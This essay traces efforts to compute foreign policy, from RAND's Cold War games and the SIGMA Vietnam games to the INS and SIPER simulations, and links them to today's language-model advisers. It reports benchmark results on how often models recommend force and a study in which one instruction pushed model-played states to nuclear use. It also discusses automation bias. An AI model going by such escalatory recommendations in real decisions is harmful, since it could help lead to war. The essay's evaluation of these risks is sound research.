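# Cold War attempts to compute foreign policy and what they teach about AI advisers

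## What it means to compute foreign policy

Since the 1950s, governments and scholars have built games, simulations, forecasting systems and computer programs meant to make decisions about war and diplomacy more scientific. The latest of these tools is the language model, an AI system that learns patterns from a large body of text and answers questions in prose. Pentagon-funded researchers are now testing such models on questions of war and peace. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses them for wargaming. Its funders include the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, both part of the Pentagon, according to the CSIS page *Futures Lab*. Members of the lab and staff of the company Scale AI tested seven models from 2024. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*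 (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes the 400 dilemmas that experts invented for the test. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept its neighbor's view that the matter is settled or to rush troops into the disputed area. On escalation questions with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked force about 17 percent of the time and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models about 45 percent, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Nobody can mark either figure right or wrong because, as Jensen and colleagues concede, such questions often have no objectively correct answer.

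Computing foreign policy means handing part of a judgment about other states to an explicit procedure. A referee with a rulebook takes over very little of the judgment, while a program that plays both sides of a crisis takes over nearly all of it, once somebody has written it. The subject matters in practice because the Pentagon now offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT through a single portal, as *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported.

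### Why officials and scholars wanted machines

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear device in August 1949, and after that a diplomatic blunder could lead to the destruction of cities on both sides. Jim Lipp, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute funded by the US Air Force, calculated that a hydrogen bomb, then still theoretical, would kill nearly two million people if used in Europe, even in the best of circumstances. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's early wargames, records that the result nearly made Lipp vomit and that he asked to leave the project.

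Leaders would also have little time to decide, because by the end of the 1950s both sides had missiles that could cross between continents in about half an hour. Generals could study hundreds of past campaigns, but no two states had ever fought a war with nuclear weapons on both sides, so nobody had experience to draw on. The lack of cases made people want models, but it also made the models very hard to check.

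Many of the people who built the systems doubted the human mind. The historian Joy Rohde, in *People of the Machine*, reports that international relations experts and US officials feared American democracy might not survive the nuclear age if it relied on human reason alone. In an abstract in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Joy Rohde publishes article in Isis on "Pax Technologica"* (2018), Rohde writes that social scientists hoped computers could overcome "innate cognitive limitations" that put decisions at risk. Social scientists also had a professional motive. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Cybernetic State*, a description of Rohde's wider project, information technology made them more relevant to policy and seemed to offer officials a way to turn messy problems, from urban blight to international conflict, into straightforward technical ones.

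According to Rohde, the designers wanted computers to help analysts, not replace them, by sifting information or providing interactive models with which analysts could reach better decisions. Rohde also argues that this aim eroded, especially as the Defense Department took a larger part after the Vietnam War, and that the later systems put correlation in place of causes and prediction in place of understanding. How far that verdict holds depends on what officials did with each system, and the cases differ. But there is a general reason to doubt that good intentions alone can keep such systems in an advisory role. People tend to accept a machine's advice against their own evidence, which is known as automation bias, so the advice can replace an official's judgment even when the official still signs the order. In a recent call for research proposals, DARPA warns that users who rely too much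 on AI decision aids may abandon correct decisions for incorrect ones.

### The tools, in the order they appeared

The political-military game came first. People play governments in an invented crisis, and a control team judges the results. The inputs are a scenario and the players' own knowledge, and the outputs are a record of moves, the arguments behind them and whatever the players learned. The form was so new at the end of the 1950s that people still raised eyebrows at the notion of grown men playing such games, as Bloomfield remarked in *Political Gaming* (1959). In *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), Goldhamer and Speier made fairly modest claims for the games at RAND. They wrote that a game could teach its players, try out a strategy before it was used in practice, and turn up problems for further research, but they did not list prediction among its uses.

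RAND's mathematicians wanted something stricter, a game of inputs and outputs with no room for opinion. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, RAND's social scientists objected that the mathematicians had only hidden their judgment in the way they defined their variables. The same objection applies to every tool that followed.

In a man-machine simulation, people make the decisions, and formulas or a computer work out the consequences. Krend (1970) describes the researcher's share of the work as programming the equations that relate one variable to another. Suppose a player who governs an invented country decides to spend more on arms this year. The equations give the country's new military strength and perhaps a drop in its citizens' satisfaction, and the player decides again. Over repeated rounds, the simulation produces these numbers and a record of how people behave in a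 world that the researcher controls.

In an all-computer simulation, the program also makes the decisions. In *National and International Systems*, a doctoral thesis, Bremer (1970) removed the players from an existing man-machine simulation to create a model called SIPER (Simulated International ProcessER). The researcher supplies starting values for each country, equations, and rules for how governments choose. The program then produces an artificial history, and the researcher can run it again as often as the computer allows, which is more often than human players could repeat a game. But the simulated governments can surprise the program's author only through the way the rules combine, not in the way a human player might.

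In event-data forecasting, coders turn newspaper reports into dated records of who did what to whom, such as State A expelling State B's ambassador. With thousands of these records, a computer can count hostile and friendly acts between two states and compare this month with earlier ones. A sudden rise may serve as an indicator, a measurable sign that a crisis or an attack is coming. The output is a trend line, an alarm or a probability. Rohde's main example is the Crisis Early Warning and Monitoring System (EWAMS), which political scientists and computer specialists designed between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, hoping to forecast conflict earlier and more accurately than human analysts. Such a system can raise an alarm without explaining why states fight, which is what Rohde means by correlation taking the place of causes.

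Rule-based programs returned to modeling how leaders reason. Experts write rules of the form "if the enemy mobilizes and the ally hesitates, then delay", the user enters the facts of a situation, and the program applies the rules until it reaches a move. A reader can follow the reasoning from facts to move and dispute any step. Rohde devotes a chapter to attempts to simulate Soviet minds in the name of artificial intelligence. DARPA (2025) described a similar goal in a notice for a program called Kallisti, asking for an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would model an adversary's values, strategies and beliefs about its situation, and use them to predict its behavior.

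An AI adviser is an AI system, today usually a language model, that gives officials forecasts, options or recommendations in ordinary prose when they type in a question or a scenario. Nobody wrote a language model's equations or rules by hand, so there is no list of assumptions to read, and a researcher has to infer them by varying the input and watching the output. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, did this with a game between two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The models playing the two states found a way out of the crisis, and did so again after the designers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their runs cannot settle whether escalation comes from the game's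 objectives or from the models' training. Still, one line of instructions seems to have mattered more than a change in the nuclear balance, and someone who read only the final transcript could not have known this.

### Why it is hard to check them

Validation means checking a model against facts that its builders did not use to build it. It differs from verification, which is checking that the program does what its author intended. A modeler who adjusts the equations until they reproduce the outbreak of war in 1914 may have verified much of the program, but the match with 1914 is not evidence that the model works.

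Early writers on simulation knew that they needed validation but said little about how to do it. Sargent and Balci's history of the subject goes back to a 1959 paper by Conway, Johnson and Maxwell that called for some assurance of validity. Fishman and Kiviat later insisted that experimenters verify and validate a model before using it, but did not explain how. For international politics, Hermann (1967), in *Validation problems in games and simulations*, examined how far games and simulations validly represent behavior, and called this question vital but only one aspect of a larger issue. Purpose also matters, since a game may be excellent for teaching diplomats to think about an opponent's options but useless for forecasting what the opponent will do. After the Cold War, *Common Challenges in IOS Modeling*, a National Academies chapter on models of individuals, organizations and societies,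 still listed validation among the difficulties in making such models useful to the military.

There are few facts against which to check a model of foreign policy. Wars are rare, so a modeler with thirty crises on record who sets ten aside for validation can test the model on only ten cases, and luck can account for much of the result. Many of the relevant records are also secret. To test a program that imitated the Soviet leadership, an American modeler would have needed to know what Soviet leaders said to one another. When a government classifies its own forecasts, outsiders cannot count how many came true.

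A warning can also change what happens. If a system forecasts a crisis, the government sends an envoy, and the month passes quietly, the forecast looks like a false alarm, even though it may have helped prevent the crisis. If the government instead responds by putting its troops on alert, it may frighten its rival into the crisis that the system forecast, and the forecast then looks like a success.

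Advice is harder to check than forecasts, since there may be no fact to compare it with. Jensen and colleagues suggest putting their scenarios to scholars and foreign policy professionals as well as to models. That would show whether the models differ from the experts, though not whether either gives wise advice. People in the field also do little checking at present. League and Dawson judge that most wargames described as analytic, meaning run as controlled experiments, lack adequate measures of statistical significance or enough control runs. Only about 2 percent of the studies that offer benchmarks (standard tests) for AI models are defense-related, by the count in CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*.

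### Rare events and false alarms

Even a system that has passed a fair test can mislead its users when the event it predicts has a low base rate. The base rate is how often an event happens across all cases, before anyone considers specific evidence. Suppose a warning system watches many countries, and a crisis breaks out in 1 of every 100 country-months (one country over one month). The system catches 90 percent of crises and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet months.

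Over 10,000 country-months there are 100 crises, and the system sounds an alarm for 90 of them. There are also 9,900 quiet months, and it sounds an alarm in 990 of those. That makes 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are real. As a formula:

P(crisis, given an alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.083

About 8 in every 100 alarms point to a real crisis. Catching more crises hardly helps, because even a system that caught every crisis would have only about 9 real ones per 100 alarms. Cutting false alarms to 1 percent of quiet months would raise the figure from 8 to about 48. Accuracy is also a poor guide, since a clerk who wrote "no crisis" every month would be right 99 percent of the time, while the system is right only 90 percent of the time.

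The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 1 percent to about 8 percent. That is high enough to justify having an analyst take a second look, but far too low to justify mobilizing an army.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability cannot be right or wrong on a single occasion, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts. The first test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the months to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of crisis, about one in ten should bring a crisis. Calibration isn't sufficient, though. In the example above, a forecaster who said "1 percent" for every country in every month would be perfectly calibrated but would never identify which countries or months were more dangerous.

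The Brier score covers more. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of a coup in country A and 20 percent in country B, and a coup follows only in A. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is (0.09 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.065. A bolder forecaster gives 100 percent for A and 60 percent for B. The gaps are 0 and 0.6, so the score is (0 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.18. The second forecaster was certain about the coup in A and was right, but still scores worse because the large miss on B outweighs the first forecaster's two small ones, and squaring widens the difference.

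For rare events, a Brier score means little without a comparison. A forecaster who always gives the base rate of 1 percent scores 0.0099, which looks excellent but adds no information. If users of the warning system treat each alarm as a certain crisis and each silence as certain peace, the system scores 0.10, ten times worse. If they instead read an alarm as an 8 percent chance of crisis and a silence as about a 0.1 percent chance, the same system scores roughly 0.0092, slightly better than the base rate.

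### Who does the judging

Scores of this kind are reliable only to the extent that the people keeping them are independent. Institutional capture occurs when those who fund, build or depend on a tool control how others judge it. This can happen without dishonesty, because a builder naturally chooses a test the tool can pass, and an office whose budget depends on the tool has little reason to commission a harder one.

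Scale AI staff helped write the CSIS benchmark, and the company also funds the Futures Lab and supplies the platform on which the lab adapts its language models. Meta, which makes the Llama models, funds the lab too. Yet Jensen and colleagues placed a Llama model among the three most inclined to escalate, and they called it high risk to use off-the-shelf models in national security decisions. This criticism of a funder's product makes it hard to argue that the funders captured the research. Outsiders still cannot repeat the test exactly, which is a weakness, because the researchers are keeping the complete set of scenarios private. They have a sound reason, since they fear contamination and plan to run the test again on newer models.

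The same four questions apply to every system, from the games at RAND to the language models: What did it compute? How did anyone check it, and against what? Who used it, and for which decision? How did it end? The third question is often hard to answer because the records may contain a briefing that impressed a general, but not show whether the general made any choice because of it. As for how they ended, some systems lost their sponsors, others disappeared into office routine, and a few came back later under another name.

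## Political games at RAND, MIT and the Pentagon, 1954–1967

RAND built two political-military games in the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game. Mathematicians designed the first. Social scientists designed the second, largely because they thought the first was absurd. John Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs the quarrel from RAND's archives. The two groups disagreed about whether a rulebook or a knowledgeable person should decide what happens after a government acts. Officials were still arguing about that ten years later, when the results of Pentagon games gave them reasons not to bomb North Vietnam.

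### Two games at RAND

Alexander Mood, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues in the mathematics division wanted to test Cold War strategies, so different players had to be able to repeat a game under the same rules. The game had nineteen countries, each with a simple economy of five commodities. The players managed these countries jointly for two weeks, each representing a center of power instead of a nation. A move could be a trade deal, an alliance, a strike fomented in a rival's territory, the stationing of troops abroad, or war. The rules then determined the consequences. Under one line in the table for hydrogen bombs, the target lost 50 percent of its capital and 30 percent of both its population and its military strength. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, the players counted only the largest loss, so a second, equal attack did no further damage. Players could not dispute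 this strong assumption about nuclear war once the game had begun.

Helmer wanted political experts to help set up such a model and supply its data, but not to use their intuition during play. He described a player as "something like an analogue computer" that took in stimuli and gave out strategic decisions. In one early round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the player in charge of an invented Middle Eastern power then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

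The social scientists rejected the game's model of politics as unrealistic. Staff at RAND's systems research laboratory added that referees could not control who knew what, because players could see one another's boards. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer replied that the players had bribed, threatened and subverted one another throughout, and that nobody had aimed for detailed realism.

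Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues answered with a game that had no set list of moves and no automatic consequences. They played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. For the last round, three senior State Department officers joined the RAND staff, and the thirteen members of the American, Soviet and Western European teams gave the game nearly all their working time for a month. To make a move, a player handed the referee a written, dated statement of what a government had decided. The referee judged whether the government could really do this, given its laws, weapons and past conduct, and the player could argue back. Only moves that passed went into the record. The player also named the governments that would learn of the move, but the referee could overrule this and leak part of the move or something false.

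Another group played "Nature", which supplied events that no government controls, such as a famine or the death of a leader. Goldhamer and Speier say they wanted to reproduce what older political theorists called fortune. The Soviet and European players had to act as they believed their assigned governments would, while the American team could try any strategy it thought best. The game therefore tested American strategies against specialists' guesses about how other governments would act.

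The Soviet team modernized its forces but avoided aggressive moves, and no team used nuclear weapons. The lack of Soviet aggression split NATO, because the Europeans would not pay for weapons until they saw a strategy that made sense. The French team kept changing its government and its commitments, to the despair of the Americans. The allies' discussions produced an analysis of the conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with Europe. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, noticed that players who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized.

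Emery attributes this restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their choices, and thinks the mathematicians' abstractions removed that feeling. Emery may be right, but the two games also differed in their players, in the time allowed for debate, and in whether a referee could refuse a move, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Emery also concedes that the mathematicians' players may simply have been testing the limits of the rules.

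Robert Specht, one of the mathematicians, fairly objected that the more realistic a game became, the harder it was to repeat, and that a game nobody can repeat cannot show that one strategy beats another. Goldhamer did not claim otherwise, and said the aim was to clarify issues through discussion. The dispute continued after both games ended. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) reported the charge that free-form games were unscientific because nobody could replicate them, and the opposite charge that rigid games lacked substance and left no room to explore alternatives.

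### Bloomfield's games and the nuclear threshold

The social scientists remained marginal at RAND, but their method spread. By 1958 the State Department was considering it for training diplomats, and Davison had taken leave to teach at MIT and run a game there. Lincoln Bloomfield, an MIT professor and former State Department official, adopted the method. His first game dealt with a crisis after the fall of the Polish government. Paul Kecskemeti, RAND's specialist on Central and Eastern Europe, took part, according to *Three Experiments in Political Gaming* (1959), by Bloomfield and Norman Padelford. MIT now gives Bloomfield and his colleagues much of the credit for modern wargaming methods, though the form of the game came from RAND.

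Of 77 participants who described their involvement in the MIT games, about 65 percent called it extreme or intense. One MIT graduate student, a firm Democrat who had played the United States, exclaimed afterward, "For the first time in my life I sympathize with John Foster Dulles," who was Eisenhower's secretary of state.

Because players took the games this seriously, the records are useful evidence of how officials talk about nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the records of 26 political-military games held between 1958 and 1972, whose players included diplomats, officers and civilian strategists. A team used nuclear weapons in only two of the games. Players showed restraint even against opponents who had no nuclear weapons, and even when a nuclear strike would have brought a tactical advantage. In one game, the designers tried to make small nuclear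 weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, but the players still saw no use for them.

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, lists the reasons Pauly found in the players' own words. Fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, the belief that nuclear weapons would not help militarily in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. Ethical arguments appeared in only three, and concern about setting a precedent in one. The more senior players were more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s, so surveys of the general public may be a poor guide to what leaders would do.

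These numbers should be read with caution, partly because players know that a game has no real consequences. Ludvik points out that Pauly's appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words, such as "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, the players' decision to avoid nuclear weapons would need no explanation, but a reader has to check the original game records to find out. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's codings debatable. Emery suggests that players made almost no moral arguments because the professional language of strategy kept them from voicing moral feelings that still guided them. This is possible, but if silence about ethics counts as a sign of hidden ethics, it is hard to see what record could count against the theory.

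Fear of retaliation was the most common reason for not using nuclear weapons, but in SIGMA I-64, a game about Vietnam, the players mentioned only that the weapons would not help.

### The SIGMA games

The Joint War Games Agency, which ran games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, brought the free-form method into the Pentagon. It usually held three or four senior or cabinet-level exercises a year, according to its *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. The SIGMA series, on Southeast Asia, included ten games between 1962 and 1967, by the count in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024). The agency also sponsored TEMPER, a computer model of world conflict.

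The 1962 game began with Laos and spread to Vietnam. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) quotes the Red team as saying afterward that it had meant to win even if that took years, while the American side seemed to want only to avoid losing. The game's lesson was that American troops, once sent in, would be there "for some time". The Agency scheduled another game for October 31, 1963, but researchers cannot find its records.

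By the spring of 1964 the question was whether bombing North Vietnam could save the South. Walt Rostow, who headed the State Department's policy planning, argued that Hanoi would call off the war to protect its few industries. On March 17 President Lyndon Johnson ordered the military to prepare for bombing, though not yet to start. Three weeks later, from April 6 to 9, the Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA I-64. The game had two moves and teams of about fifteen players, according to the Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. Blue played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in the South), and Yellow played China. Each team described its actions in written messages. Control, a team of experts, then judged the results without fixed rules and wrote the next stage of the scenario. Most players came from the middle ranks, up to brigadier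 general. In *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* (1964), Bundy, the national security adviser, accepted an invitation to take part and assigned an aide, Michael Forrestal, to play China.

Blue escalated, and Hanoi sent more troops south instead of giving way. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who played in the game, writes in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that it ended with Washington having to choose between greatly expanding the war, which the players feared might bring in China as in Korea, and backing down and losing credibility.

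In September the Agency tried again with much more senior players. *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy* proposed the date, and Bundy agreed to play. The other players included General Earle Wheeler, who by then chaired the Joint Chiefs; John McCone, the director of the CIA; General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff; Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense; and John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense who, Hoover Institution panelists believe, played for Red. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) drew on the account of Robert Johnson, the State Department official who had led a study of Rostow's idea, and reported that Wheeler headed the team playing Hanoi in a game late that summer. Wheeler made it clear that in Hanoi's place he would not have yielded to the bombing. The September scenario reached April 1965.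 American aircraft struck the North on April 2, but Control reported no sign that Hanoi was halting its offensive. Viet Cong attacks increased at once, and the communists in Laos began to move as well. The result was much the same as in the April game.

Later games took up negotiation. The *SIGMA I-66 Final Report* covers a senior game held from September 13 to 22, 1966, and includes the transcript of a filmed summary and the players' critiques. By then the real bombing had gone on for a year and a half, and Blue and Control still disagreed about whether it could bring Hanoi to negotiate.

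### Did the games predict the war?

The boldest claims for the games came from a speaker at the Hoover Institution event, who said they had forecast a major bombing campaign for early spring 1965 and a Marine landing at Da Nang on February 26. The real campaign began on March 2, and the Marines landed on March 8. These forecasts are less impressive than they sound, because many of the people playing the United States were helping to plan what it would do. Their games would be expected to reproduce the plan, and perhaps its timetable.

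The historian and general H. R. McMaster, whom *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes, writes that by the end of SIGMA I-64 the fighting had lasted five years and drawn in 500,000 American troops. American troop strength in Vietnam did later pass 500,000. But the games usually covered two to four months of imagined time, and SIGMA I-64 had only two moves, so nobody could have played through five years. The figures probably come from a projection or from the discussion afterward. Ford gives neither figure for the April game.

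Of the games' forecasts, the one about Hanoi deserves credit. Johnson's advisers expected limited bombing to change North Vietnam's behavior, but in the games North Vietnam responded with more troops, as it did in the war. Here the players had to judge an opponent rather than simply act out their own plans, and their judgment was more accurate than the assumption behind the bombing strategy.

The games also got things wrong. In SIGMA I-64, Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in July 1964 and charmed the United Nations in fluent English, holding up photographs of civilians killed by American bombs, but nothing like that happened. China did send engineers and antiaircraft troops to North Vietnam, but it never entered the ground war as it had in Korea. Since the United States never invaded the North, the players' fear of Chinese intervention was never tested. It is harder to judge how well the games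 predicted public opinion. Ford and a CIA colleague told McCone after the April game that it had seriously understated opposition at home and abroad, while other players thought Control had exaggerated it. Johnson had wide public support when he first sent combat troops, but lost it later.

LeMay objected that the games gave too little weight to airpower. The Joint Chiefs wanted to hit North Vietnam hard from the start, and the historian Mark Moyar complains that the SIGMA games glossed over this debate. The games are good evidence against gradual pressure, Johnson's policy, but weaker evidence about the heavy early bombing that the Chiefs wanted and the United States did not try.

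Ten games about one war also count as little more than a single case. Jacquelyn Schneider, the political scientist who directs Hoover's wargaming program, told a Hoover Institution podcast (2024) that "even a blind squirrel can find a nut", and that other games had given correct warnings that went unheeded, including a 1990s exercise on occupying Iraq. People remember the games that came true, so without a count of the Agency's games that proved wrong, nobody can say how often an official who trusted such a game would have been right.

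### Who heard the warning

Schneider and Ganz report that the games' final reports went to senior cabinet officials and were discussed at the State Department and the National Security Council, but they have found no evidence that the results went beyond Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to President Johnson. Robert Johnson believed that the president had probably read the findings of the wider study. The game papers in the LBJ Library's *SIGMA I-'66, Game Documentation* (1966) come from the White House's National Security File, so at least the president's staff received some of them.

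George Ball, the under secretary of state, took the April game seriously. He asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown that they would not work, and apparently got no answer. On October 5 Ball sent Rusk, McNamara and Bundy a long memorandum against escalation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the memorandum records no formal discussion of it until November 7, four days after the presidential election.

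It is less clear that the games changed McCone's mind. Schneider and Ganz say that they lowered his confidence in bombing, but Ford shows that he had questioned bombing in March, before the first game of 1964, and then became more supportive of it. By late May he was telling colleagues to "go in hard" against the North if they went in at all.

Others rejected the results outright. Bundy found the conclusion "too harsh". McNamara thought the games put too much weight on human emotions and too little on rational calculation of damage, an objection close to the one RAND's mathematicians had made to free-form play. Players also said that Control was only guessing how much the Viet Cong could endure or what the American public would accept. They were right, and the Agency had no record of past forecasts to show that its guesses were any good. But the belief that bombing would persuade Hanoi to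 stop was also an untested guess. *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* makes the sensible point that officials could doubt the games as predictions and still use them to reexamine their own assumptions.

Schneider attributes the failure to timing. She argues that games change minds when players have not yet formed a view, as with the Berlin crisis games that the economist Thomas Schelling ran at Camp David, which officials recalled when a real crisis came. By 1964 McNamara already knew what he wanted to do. McMaster stresses that, because of the election, President Johnson wanted a policy that would let him avoid a controversial choice. He also suspects that the administration used the games partly to make the Joint Chiefs feel consulted. Robert Johnson is more sympathetic to the officials. He says his group could offer no other strategy that might save South Vietnam, and policymakers would not accept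 a settlement that they expected to end in a communist takeover.

These explanations are compatible, and in all of them the failure lay in how officials received the advice. The games gave a clear warning about Hanoi's likely response twice in 1964, and some of the people who would have to act on it played in the second game. The Agency kept providing games after the bombing had begun. SIGMA II-65 opened on July 26, 1965, for officers up to major general, and their superiors were to discuss a video summary later. On July 28, with two days of play left, Johnson announced that American forces in Vietnam would grow from 75,000 to 125,000.

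## Simulating nations: the Inter-Nation Simulation and TEMPER, 1957–1970

In 1957 Harold Guetzkow, a political scientist at Northwestern University, began replacing some of the control team's guesses in political-military games with formulas. The resulting Inter-Nation Simulation (INS) was a man-machine simulation in which people governed invented countries, while formulas determined how the economies grew and whether the governments survived. By 1965 the Joint War Games Agency had a much larger model, TEMPER, in which the program computed the governments' decisions too.

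### A round of the Inter-Nation Simulation

Guetzkow and four colleagues described the simulation in a 1963 book, *Simulation in International Relations*. A run usually had at least five countries with made-up names and two or more players in each. One player headed the government, another handled foreign affairs, and in some versions a third was out of office and wanted to get in. Every country began with a stock of basic capability, a single number that stood for its people, resources and industry. The players split this stock among consumer goods, arms and investment. Countries converted capability into each of these at different rates, so a country that produced arms more efficiently than consumer goods had a reason to trade. Players also wrote to one another, held conferences, signed alliances, gave aid and went to war.

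At the end of the round, which took about an hour and stood for roughly a year, the researchers ran the players' decisions through the formulas. One gave each government a score from 1 to 10 for the satisfaction of its "validators", the people whose support it needed, such as voters, a ruling party or the generals. The score rose with consumption and with the country's military strength relative to its likely enemies. Each country also had a number from 1 to 10 for decision latitude, meaning how far its government could ignore the validators. With S for satisfaction and L for latitude, the chance of staying in office was:

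P(stay in office) = 0.01 × (11 − L) × S + 0.1 × (L − 1)

With satisfaction at 5, a democracy with a latitude of 2 has a 55 percent chance of keeping its government, and a dictatorship with a latitude of 9 has a 90 percent chance. If the democracy's players shift spending from arms to consumer goods and raise satisfaction to 7, their chance rises to 73 percent. The same shift raises the dictator's chance only to 94 percent. The researchers drew a random number to decide whether a government fell. A democratic leader in an arms race therefore had a personal reason to end it, whereas in the free-form games the control team had to supply any domestic pressure.

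Nobody had measured the 0.01 and the 0.1 in that formula. They are convenient numbers that make a government with perfectly satisfied validators certain to survive, whatever its latitude. But researchers can check a written formula in ways they can't check a referee's hunch. In 1966 two researchers on Guetzkow's project, Robert Pendley and Charles Elder, compared the simulation's treatment of office-holding with theory and data on the stability of real governments, in a study that Bremer cites. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, lists more than a dozen papers on validity by people in or near the project and calls this persistent concern with validity one of the project's great strengths.

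Guetzkow hoped that policymakers would one day use simulations to track their successes and failures and to try out other plans. In practice, mainly teachers and researchers used the Inter-Nation Simulation. Teachers used it in high school and university classes, and some government agencies used it as a teaching exercise. The few comparisons that Thorson had seen did not find it clearly better than case studies. Researchers used it to run experiments that would be impossible with real nations. Richard Brody, for example, let nuclear weapons spread to more countries partway through the runs and watched the two opposing alliances loosen.

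### Replaying July 1914

In the summer of 1961, Charles and Margaret Hermann tried a more direct check. With money from a US Navy research program on deterrence, they ran the simulation twice at Northwestern as a replay of the crisis that led to the First World War. They wanted to see whether it would reproduce features of the real crisis (Hermann and Hermann, 1967, *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I*).

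Students played the leaders of five powers (Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia), and Serbia had no players. The researchers chose which leaders to represent by actual influence as well as rank. France's president and premier were on a mission to Russia in July 1914, and the minister standing in at the foreign ministry was a novice, so the researchers chose Philippe Berthelot, the official he relied on. For Austria-Hungary they passed over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old and recovering from an illness, and chose the foreign minister, Berchtold, and the army's chief of staff, Conrad. They listed each man's personality traits from written sources and used personality tests to match students to the roles. The trait lists were the weakest part of the design, because there were few sources for each man and no second reader checked the traits. The Hermanns call the traits tentative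 approximations.

The players received a history of the world up to the crisis, statements of their country's policy, a sketch of their own character, and diplomatic messages from 1914, all disguised. The simulation had no geography, so the players' own maps recorded who felt close to whom. The Hermanns found the map results too ambiguous to include in the article.

Two runs are too few to judge such a replay by whether the students went to war. If the real chance of a general war in late July 1914 was one in two, and the simulation captured this perfectly, both runs would end in war a quarter of the time, both would end in peace a quarter of the time, and they would split the other half of the time. A perfect simulation could therefore produce any of these results. The Hermanns say that their two runs are enough only to illustrate what a larger program of research could do, and that their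 work examines a way of evaluating simulations more than it validates this one.

The Hermanns' other method was to test general claims about how leaders behave. A team at Stanford University had coded documents from 1914 for expressions of hostility and statements about military capability, and had argued that leaders who feel threatened enough will fight even when they believe they are the weaker side. The Hermanns had the students' messages coded in the same way. Separate coders agreed fairly well, with reliability scores of .82 for hostility and .83 for capability, where 1 is perfect agreement. The result of a test could still depend on which countries the researchers counted. For one comparison the Hermanns took their 1914 figures from Dina Zinnes, a political scientist who studied hostility in the crisis. When Zinnes ran a similar test with Serbia included, the result was no longer statistically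 significant. This weakens the finding, because Serbia was central to the July crisis.

The disguise may also have failed. Students who recognized July 1914 would know what had happened next, and could try to avoid it or feel obliged to act it out. Afterward the Hermanns gave the students a list of historical events and asked which ones the simulation resembled. Most ticked several, so their answers didn't show whether the game had felt more like 1914 than like Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. Some evidence suggests that a messenger pointed out the parallel to several players near the end of one run. Six of the nine messengers, who carried everyone's notes and so saw more of the crisis than any player, reported a likeness to the First World War. The Hermanns doubted whether to publish a pilot study, but did so because copies of the Navy's report had run out while other scholars kept discussing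 the runs. Nobody had carried out a fuller historical series by then.

### Programs without players

Bremer turned Guetzkow's man-machine simulation into SIPER, which kept its economic and political formulas. In each period a simulated government takes in information about the others, sets its goals, allocates its resources, and then considers trade, aid and diplomatic conflict in a fixed order. The consequences become the situation it faces in the next period. Arms races and spirals of conflict emerged from these rules, though no rule specified them.

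Bremer created 24 artificial worlds of five nations each and tested whether three national characteristics were related to fourteen kinds of behavior in the same way as among real nations. SIPER, which used rules in place of players, matched the real world in about two-thirds of the relationships, while the version with human players matched it in just under half. One reason may be that students playing for an afternoon are poor stand-ins for governments. Another is that Bremer wrote the rules after years of other people's validation studies and could learn from them, while each new group of players started fresh.

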